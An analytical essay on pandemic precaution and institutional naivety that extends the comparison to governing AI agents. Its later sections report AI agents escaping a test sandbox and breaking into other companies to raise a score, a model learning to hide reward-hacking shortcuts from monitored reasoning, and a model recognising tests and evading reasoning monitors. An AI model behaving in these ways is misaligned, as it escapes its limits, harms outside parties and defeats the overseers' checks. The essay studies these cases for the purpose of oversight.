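A test for one virus can miss another. Metagenomics avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample, so doctors don't have to guess what to look for. The UK government (2026) plans to expand a hospital programme of this kind in England from 10 trusts to as many as 30.

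### When precaution is worth its cost

Suppose officials fear that a virus has some property, such as spreading through the air. A measure costs C and, if the virus does have the property, prevents a loss of L. If the probability of the property is p, the expected benefit is p × L. The measure is worthwhile when this is more than C, which means

p > C / L.

If the loss from a threat would be twenty times the cost of preventing it, officials should act once its probability is above 5%. For example, a hospital might be able to prevent £20 million of harm to staff by spending £1 million on respirators, if the chance of airborne spread is 10% and the respirators are needed only in that case. Over ten such outbreaks, it would spend £10 million and on average prevent £20 million of harm in total, even though about nine of the ten purchases would prove unnecessary.

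Each measure has its own threshold. The costs and losses in this table are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if the virus is airborne | Worth doing above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening windows | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Respirators for ward staff | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Closing restaurants | 60 | 150 | 40% |

At a probability of 10%, officials would open windows and hand out respirators but leave restaurants open, without having to declare whether the virus was airborne. Each measure's threshold also depends on how well it works. If respirators prevent only half as much harm on real wards as assumed in the table, their threshold doubles to 10%.

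The simple rule treats the decision as final, but officials can often wait for a study, or start a measure and stop it later. Let f be the share of the loss that becomes unavoidable while they wait, and r the share of the cost they will have spent by the time the answer arrives. If the fear is right, they pay the full cost either way, but acting now saves f × L. If it is wrong, acting now wastes r × C. Acting now is therefore better when

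p × f × L > (1 − p) × r × C.

With a loss twenty times the cost, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Waiting makes 10% of the loss unavoidable | Waiting makes 50% of the loss unavoidable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole cost is spent at once | 33% | 9% |
| Only 10% of the cost is spent before the answer comes | 5% | 1% |

When an answer is coming soon and waiting does little harm, an irreversible measure needs a much higher probability than 5%. A measure that officials can easily stop needs a lower probability. Waiting is seldom harmless when an epidemic grows severalfold each week, so the right-hand column is usually more realistic.

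The formula doesn't correct for naivety, because the officials who use it also estimate p. If their experience of earlier viruses leads them to put the chance of airborne spread at 1%, they will withhold respirators and believe they have followed the rule. Wider membership and outside challenge can improve the estimate.

### Scarce protection has to be ranked

A hospital with 1,000 respirators and 3,000 staff cannot protect everyone, whatever the threshold, so it has to rank staff by how much they would benefit from a respirator. The English plan would rank workers by their exposure, whether they can work safely without the equipment, how much other critical workers depend on them, and the wider effect on society.

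The plan also treats protective equipment as a last resort, following the general workplace safety principle that employers should first remove or reduce a hazard. In the statement published by BOHS, CATA's leaders object that a respirator is the only option for staff who care for an infectious patient at close quarters. They have a point about bedside care, because ventilation may not remove aerosol before a nurse breathes it in.

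### The false alarm of 1976

Early in 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the 1918 influenza virus, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base when vaccination began in October, and no pandemic followed. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 in all.

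It was still reasonable to prepare. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, the expected toll was 2,000 deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. The government could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak, but influenza might then have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. David Sencer, who lost his job as CDC director after the affair, later argued that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake.

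An agency that acts at a probability of 5% will raise a false alarm 19 times out of 20. If each false alarm does as much harm through lost trust as the measure itself does, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to about 9.5%. The loss of trust is hard to measure, but Sandman's account of WHO suggests that agencies take it seriously. The UK government acknowledges in its 2026 principles that responding early can mean large responses to outbreaks that never become pandemics. Telling the public this beforehand might limit the loss of trust, though that is largely untested.

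### Precaution on both sides

People can cite precaution in support of opposite policies. A minister might, as a precaution, either close schools to limit the spread of the virus or keep them open to avoid lost learning. House says that experts had serious concerns about lockdown-like measures well before 2020, including that they might make infections worse overall, and objects to the idea that officials should have set these concerns aside.

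In principle the formula handles this, because C includes the harm a measure does. But officials may not know C or the loss the measure would prevent very well. If C for closing schools is between 10 and 60 units and the loss prevented is between 50 and 100, the threshold could be as low as 10% or as high as 120%, in which case closing schools would never be worthwhile.

Restrictions on hospital visits show how much harm a precaution can do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes patients who died alone because hospitals had restricted visits to limit infection. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, recommends that any future restrictions on visitors be as mild, brief and local as possible. This would make them easier to reverse, though it leaves open when to impose them.

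### What Britain had adopted by late 2026

In its reply to the Module 1 report, the UK government accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been and promised a new strategy. It also held a national rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, with thousands of participants. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the main exercise ran on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 and covered, in turn, the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

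The exercise used neither influenza nor a coronavirus, which was a sensible response to the charge of preparing for the last pandemic. But participants knew they were rehearsing a pandemic, so the exercise could hardly test whether they would recognise one. Publication has also been slow by Hallett's standard. Ministers told Parliament in January 2026 that a last phase, on recovery, would follow that summer and a report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026), about a year after the main exercise.

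The government published its strategy on 25 March 2026, the same day as its reply to the Module 2 report. The table lists some of the plans for England.

| Planned reform | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Response plans for the four non-respiratory routes | By March 2027 |
| A draft law with powers for any kind of pandemic | By March 2027 |
| A model for distributing scarce protective equipment | 2027 to 2028 |
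| Evidence reviews of protective measures for the other routes | 2027 to 2028 |
| Contact tracing that can expand in any pandemic | 2028 to 2030 |
| Surveillance systems ready to activate | 2028 to 2030 |

The strategy breaks with the 2011 influenza plan by making containment the aim when cases are few. The targets for stocks of protective equipment now allow for asymptomatic transmission. Officials are also planning how to move from specialist care for a few dangerous infections to care for large numbers, a gap that the two British programmes left between them before 2020. However, there is still only one worst-case scenario. It now describes an unmitigated pandemic of any respiratory disease, with 840,000 deaths, almost the same number as in the influenza plan. Early action depends on surveillance and contact tracing, but their reforms are among the last due.

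Exercise Pegasus had revealed unclear infection control guidance and too little capacity for fit testing, and the health department was already planning a new expert committee on infection control. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), published on 14 September, set out further actions on the ten recommendations. The Inquiry's seventh report, as summarised by Hits Radio, found that people asked to isolate had too little financial and practical support. In the strategy, the government promises to plan for support such as food. The government runs a public dashboard of its progress, and Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* describes a separate one launched by bereaved families.

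### Mpox from 2022

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began spreading around the world in May 2022. Doctors knew it mainly as an infection that people in Central and West Africa caught from animals or from someone in their household. The new outbreak spread mostly through sex between men, and many patients had only a few genital sores, which looked like herpes or syphilis. Nigerian doctors had described similar patients after an outbreak in 2017 and suggested that sex might be spreading the virus, but health agencies elsewhere paid little attention, which fits the idea of institutional naivety quite well.

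Agencies then adapted faster than they had in 2020. British hospitals already classed mpox as a dangerous infection that might be airborne, so staff caring for admitted patients wore respirators, and officials relaxed the rules as they learned more. Hallett later recommended a similar approach. Belgian researchers retested swabs from 224 men who had visited a sexual health clinic and found four infections, three of them in men without symptoms. By November, researchers at the UK Health Security Agency had published evidence of presymptomatic transmission. WHO's director-general declared an international emergency in July, although most of his expert committee opposed it.

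But American doctors again struggled to get tests in the first weeks, and rich countries again took most of the vaccine. Agencies also had advantages they had lacked in 2020: the virus was already known, it spread more slowly, and smallpox vaccines worked against it.

### H5N1 in American cattle from 2024

Early in 2024, vets in Texas saw dairy cows giving less milk, but tests for the usual cattle diseases found no cause. Few people expected influenza in cows. After cats on affected farms died, vets had samples tested for influenza, and on 25 March the US government confirmed H5N1, a bird influenza virus. Genetic evidence suggests that it had been spreading among cows for months.

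The first person known to have caught the virus from these cows was a farm worker whose only symptom was red eyes, so a search for coughs and fevers would have missed him. In July the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser, who had led the 2004 work on isolation, warned through the Science Media Centre that the risk of an influenza pandemic had risen over the past year. At first CDC mainly tested exposed workers who had symptoms. In November, more than seven months after the first infected herd was confirmed, it reported antibodies in 8 of 115 dairy workers, some of whom recalled no illness, and extended testing to workers who had a high-risk exposure but no symptoms.

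Unfamiliarity explains the delay in finding influenza in cows, but it poorly explains the slow testing of people, because influenza was the disease American planners knew best. Responsibility was divided between agricultural and health agencies, farmers could lose money if their herds tested positive, and many workers had reason to avoid officials. These obstacles would have remained even if everyone had understood the virus.

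In 2024 Finland offered the vaccine to workers exposed to infected animals, while the United States and Britain bought doses to hold in reserve. Stockpiling follows the lesson Neustadt and Fineberg drew from 1976. Finland's choice is also defensible, because it vaccinated only a small group at unusually high risk. By early 2025 the United States had confirmed 70 human cases and one death, with no known spread from person to person.

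## The comparison with AI agents, 2020 to 2026

Hallett and others wrote their rules for diseases, but some people expect institutions to repeat the failures of 2020 with AI agents, which can, for example, write and run code by themselves. Hardly anyone used such agents when the pandemic began. By June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

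### The argument in four premises

The argument from the pandemic to AI agents has four premises:

1. The pandemic gave governments precedents, warnings and some time to act.
2. Many governments used these badly because the virus did not fit the categories they had planned for.
3. AI agents fit existing categories even worse.
4. Institutions have not improved enough since 2020 to do better.

If all four are true, we should expect institutions to misread AI agents as well.

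Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this argument during the first wave in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which considered a future where AI advances gradually. By the definition she used, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so this is slow only compared with a system becoming powerful almost overnight.

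Krakovna argued that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved, though she called the argument fairly speculative. Many people think gradual progress is safer because institutions can learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree on the problem in time. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS but did not adapt the lessons to a virus with somewhat different properties, such as spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Dismissing the danger looked more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic. Krakovna expected the same with AI.

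In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed it and added evidence on both sides. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the alpha variant for fear of cancelling Christmas, and countries had banned travel over omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least when the warning signs are familiar. That condition matters because, under premise 3, AI agents are unlike anything institutions have seen before.

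Krakovna wrote about general AI, not agents in particular, and blamed institutional incompetence more broadly than premise 2 does. The pandemic supports premise 2 for some decisions, such as testing only people linked to China, but the worst failures of autumn 2020 were largely political. Politics will affect AI policy too, so this is no reason for optimism, but it does change the remedy, because a minister who already understands the danger doesn't need a better category for it.

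### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but doubted that it revealed much about AI, partly because of the difference in timescale. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. This was too slow for the virus, but Shah expected the important decisions about AI to be spread over several years.

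Shah is right that AI probably leaves more time, even if it improves quickly. An epidemic that doubles every three days doubles 20 times in two months. If some dangerous ability of AI agents doubled every four months, it would double only six times in two years. But governments took two months to act, and correcting a mistaken belief often took much longer. British hospitals waited until January 2022 for new advice on respirators. The health department had four years to follow up Exercise Alice and largely failed to. Shah accepted that AI might never produce a moment of crisis that forces quick decisions.

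Shah also thought the pandemic had posed many new problems. In an ordinary epidemic, for instance, a country that runs out of masks can buy them from a country without the disease. Shah thought misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, was different. Its effects would become more serious as systems grew more powerful, but its underlying causes would change little, so researchers could study them in weaker systems first.

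Another reader was surprised by the idea that AI would bring fewer new problems than a virus, and replied that many of the failures of 2020 involved simple problems that people already understood. Shah conceded that novelty did not explain the failures away, but kept the view about the causes of misalignment. The concession makes the general outlook worse, but it also weakens premise 2, because if institutions fail at familiar problems, their failure with an unfamiliar one is poor evidence that unfamiliarity was the cause.

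A third objection was that AI researchers hope to use the failures of weaker systems to prevent failures in powerful ones, rather than wait for a disaster and then mobilise. Shah therefore thought the right comparison was with what governments did to prevent pandemics before 2020. Krakovna replied that governments could have reduced contact with wild animals and improved laboratory safety. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely but did not think they could eliminate the risk.

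Finally, people did reduce the harm, and Shah estimated that they had cut deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. On this reasoning, anyone who predicts the future of AI from the pandemic alone should expect serious damage but not extinction. Shah did not personally accept the reasoning, and offered it only as an answer to people who infer from civilisation's failures that it will fail at AI alignment. It answers them quite well, but halving the deaths is a meaningful achievement in a pandemic, and some failures with AI might not allow a partial success.

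Another critic thought that the effects of AI would be as obvious as those of cars, whereas the virus was invisible at first. Krakovna agreed that gradual progress was a reason for optimism, and said she was not very confident in the analogy. But she doubted that visible effects would persuade everyone. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she thought, some people would take the risks more seriously, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

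### Using a crisis

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who had worked on the pandemic, tried to specify when its lessons apply. *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit, 2022) gives four conditions: the crisis lasts weeks or years, governments have some role in it, people can see at least part of the danger, and the public is involved. The lessons would be much less useful if an AI system escaped and became overwhelmingly powerful within hours.

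Kulveit also saw opportunities in a crisis. During the pandemic, Western governments closed their borders and paid large parts of the population unconditionally, policies that had not been seriously considered a few months earlier. People can use such a moment only if they already have a proposal, a team of experts and the right contacts. Kulveit thought that people concerned about the long-term future were good at work that takes years, such as basic research, but had few of the skills needed to act within weeks.

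Chatham House, a British policy institute, has since made detailed suggestions for such preparation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares the pandemic with two other crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on new capital rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, and Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyberattacks. COVID-19 also had the scale and urgency to produce cooperation, but it left few lasting international mechanisms, an outcome the paper calls "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid".

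The paper attributes the success of the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood its causes, institutions already existed, and some of them had the authority to act quickly. During the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and WHO could not enforce anything. Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The conditions are still useful for thinking about an AI crisis, because people might well disagree about whether an accident, a malicious user or the model itself had caused it.

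Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis before it happens. Governments would draft treaties, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency instead of only an advisory role. Developers would prepare ways to shut down models and would share more information with governments.

Like a playbook, a treaty drafted in advance relies on assumptions about what the crisis will look like. Britain's influenza strategy, prepared years before 2020, misled officials. Wilkinson and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing agreements made of modules that governments could combine to suit the event. They do not discuss the risk that officials would misread the crisis and choose the wrong modules.

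In their view, international AI governance has also failed because the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and international bodies lack power. They explicitly reject the naivety argument's explanation, a lack of foresight. If they are right, governments could understand AI agents perfectly and still fail to cooperate.

### AI as normal technology

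In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They reject the idea that AI needs a new category and think it is a mistake to treat it as something like a separate species.

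In ecological terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that the new predator is much like a familiar one, so the main danger is over-response. They do not use this comparison, but it shows where they disagree with premise 3.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system that misreads instructions so badly would never control anything critical. They acknowledge that a system might instead behave well in tests and badly later, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect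 banks or power grids whether or not the model is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Research might similarly settle whether catastrophic misalignment is possible. Until then, Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for estimating its probability, since there are no past cases to count and no precise model.

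This directly challenges the precaution rule, p > C / L, because officials cannot apply it without a probability. They still have to make decisions when they lack a reliable one, as they did about airborne spread in March 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They favour measures that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Under the rule, these measures are cheap enough, or useful enough for other reasons, to be worthwhile at almost any probability.

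*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tries to correct the impression that "normal" means predictable. It says that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. This advice is closer to the lessons of the pandemic than the title suggests, although it is more hopeful about ordinary institutions learning as they go.

Narayanan has since written in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds, but might stop applying if there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In a September 2026 post, he still saw no intelligence explosion near, but wrote that a fully closed loop of AI improving AI could break the balance that keeps people in control. He called that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power. The developers who want a way to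 slow AI down worry about the same loop, so the two sides disagree more about how soon it might happen than about what would be dangerous.

### Have institutions noticed?

The lowest level of naivety is failing to recognise a threat at all. In 2026, neither the leading AI developers nor the US Congress is at this level.

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the next day there were more than 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate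 slowdown.

Company leaders had similar concerns. In June Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development. OpenAI helped word the July statement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. OpenAI said in its own statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI may at some point accelerate development so much that the world has to pace it. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation for it in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

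The warnings were also more concrete than in earlier years. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident made OpenAI pause its training.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

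Krakovna had feared that no consensus would form until it was too late. By late 2026 there was still no consensus, but many of the people best placed to see the danger had described it publicly. This was an improvement on February 2020, when the heads of health agencies, Altman's closest equivalents, were mostly calling for calm. However, the signatories were mainly concerned with how fast AI develops, which they could recognise without understanding how it behaves.

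They also gave a reason for not slowing down by themselves that has little to do with naivety. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind and barely delays the others. Governments in the pandemic had an easier choice, because one government could act without waiting for the rest. New Zealand's lockdown protected New Zealanders even when other countries let the virus spread. This difference, which neither Krakovna nor Kulveit mentions, makes the AI problem harder than the pandemic in a way that better understanding would not fix.

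### Which category fits an agent?

An institution at the second level recognises the threat but responds as if it were a familiar one. To judge whether this is happening with AI agents, we need to know which categories people are using for them.

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that an advanced AI model resembles any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

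Many of the precautions companies already take with employees carry over well to AI agents. Companies limit what each employee can open, keep records of what they do and withdraw access when something looks wrong. These precautions work whether an employee is careless, dishonest or under someone else's influence, so a company can apply them to an agent without knowing why it might misbehave. Similarly, people could follow Japan's advice to avoid the three Cs (closed spaces, crowded places and close-contact settings) before scientists had settled how the virus spread.

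Other controls depend on insiders being separate people. Many companies require a second person to approve a risky payment. If one employee in 1,000 is dishonest, independently of the others, both people will be dishonest in only one pair in a million. But if one model in 1,000 has a dangerous tendency and is checked by a copy of itself, the copy has the same tendency, so the risk stays at one in 1,000. Companies also deter employees with dismissal and prosecution, which may not deter an agent. Nadella's comparison would mislead a company only if it copied these controls without checking whether they still worked.

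The table adds three other categories. The third row's category comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of attempts to control AI like nuclear weapons, and the fourth row's comes from their own view. The assumptions in the other two rows are not theirs or Nadella's.

| Category | What it gets right about agents | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software product | Developers can test it, record what it does and correct it | It behaves in use as it did in testing |
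| Insider | It may misuse access that it legitimately has | Each insider is a separate person who can be vetted and deterred |
| Controlled weapon | Some abilities are too dangerous for everyone to have | A physical bottleneck, such as enriched uranium, limits who can build one |
| Normal technology | Organisations adopt it gradually and fix what goes wrong | Failures appear while little is at stake |

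AI agents partly fit each category, much as SARS-CoV-2 shared some features with influenza and others with SARS. Nobody can measure whether agents fit worse than the virus did, so premise 3 is hard to prove as stated. Existing plans can still help when the fit is poor. A government could combine parts of its SARS and influenza plans, and a company could restrict an agent's access as it would an employee's while testing every copy for shared flaws as it would software.

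The OpenAI incident is a good test of the categories because the harm happened during testing, the stage that people who think of agents as software expect to be safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills in Congress, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule tied only to release may not cover what an agent does before then, just as COVID testing rules tied to travel missed people who had caught the virus without travelling. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model much earlier.

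### When the visible signs disappear

Fever checks failed because many infectious people had no fever. The equivalent worry about AI agents is that developers look for visible misbehaviour and miss the rest. Krakovna mentioned symptomless spread only as an example of how the virus differed from SARS, and she did not make the closer comparison with AI below.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as plans for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for shortcuts in one training run had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

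Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, so anyone who judged the model by that reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures roughly show how much appearances differed from reality. The table is based on a starting count of 100 shortcuts and the assumption that their number rose by the same 26%.

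| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The shortcuts the model mentioned fell by about a tenth, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The penalty hid the shortcuts as paracetamol can hide an infection. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change.

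The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts without mentioning them. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google noticed the problem and published it, which also counts against premise 4. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A health agency that published evidence against its own fever checks, and changed them, would have done well in early 2020.

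Cheng describes another property that developers measured late. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

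A safety test can lose much of its value when dangerous models recognise it. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, because most dangerous models recognise it, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. A developer who treats the second result like the first makes the same mistake as a government that took its few confirmed cases to mean there was little local spread.

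METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

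METR's statement is worrying because the main reason for thinking the models are safe will weaken as they improve. It is also encouraging, because METR told the public how little its evidence could rule out, which is what Agoritsa Baka thought European health agencies should have done about symptomless spread. AI evaluators seem to have understood the problem of missing signs earlier than health officials did, though they have not solved it.

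### Acting too slowly or too much

At the third level, an institution chooses a suitable response but carries it out badly. This may be the most likely failure with AI agents. Transformer reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If developers release a much stronger model every six months, three generations would appear in that time. The safety institutes that Wilkinson and colleagues want to strengthen still mostly advise and monitor.

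Even critics of drastic regulation share this concern about government. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience needs only ordinary policymaking, but "we are not great at normal policymaking." Many agencies and local bodies would have to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. They therefore accept much of premise 4 but reject premise 3.

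Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about the fourth level, an excessive response. Governments could restrict who may build or release AI to keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. But the basic techniques are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to respond to each leak with tighter controls, until officials decide what researchers may publish.

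They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that companies build in access for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Restrictions on AI could likewise stop defenders from using it to find security flaws before attackers do.

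The encryption precedent shows that governments can overestimate a danger from software, but not that they are doing so now. Unlike encryption software, AI agents can break into other companies' systems during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their preferred policies could backfire. Making powerful AI widely available prevents a few companies or governments from controlling it, but would make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. People can cite caution as a reason to release powerful AI or to restrict it, just as they could for closing schools or keeping them open.

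By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the three proposals, so there was little federal regulation that could count as excessive. Hallett's finding that earlier inaction left British ministers no alternative to lockdown may be relevant here. On AI, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that governments which neglect resilience may later resort to more burdensome and less effective measures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

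Unlike the virus, AI agents come from known companies, which can inspect a model, retrain it, record its actions and withdraw it. This makes control much easier in principle and supports Shah's point about prevention. The advantage does not extend to open-weight models, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The known developers of AI agents also control most of the evidence about them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. In January 2020, governments similarly depended on Wuhan's officials for evidence about the virus. But doctors elsewhere could study the virus as soon as infected travellers arrived, whereas outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

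People want AI agents, whereas nobody wanted the virus. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Lockdowns were also costly, but the cost came from fighting the disease, which governments had no reason to preserve. With AI, governments have to reduce the risk without losing a product that many of their citizens use and invest in. AI regulators will therefore face stronger opposition than a health agency trying to stop an epidemic.

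AI agents change faster than the virus did. Estimates of incubation and presymptomatic spread from early 2020 stayed useful for about a year, until new variants replaced the original strain. A developer can replace a model within months, and the new one may have different weaknesses. If Shah is right that the causes of misalignment change little, lessons about those causes would carry over to new models even when measurements of a particular model did not. The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether he is right. The silent shortcuts are consistent with his view, since developers had known for years that systems exploit badly chosen scores, but agents' ability to hide such shortcuts from a monitor that reads their reasoning is newer.

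The most important difference may be that agents can respond to countermeasures. The virus evolved, but it could not recognise an airport scanner, and taking more temperatures did not make fever rarer among infected people. If a developer repeatedly trains a model against a check, the model may learn to pass the check without becoming safer, as in Google's run. A developer therefore has to keep some checks out of training altogether to be able to tell whether the training worked.
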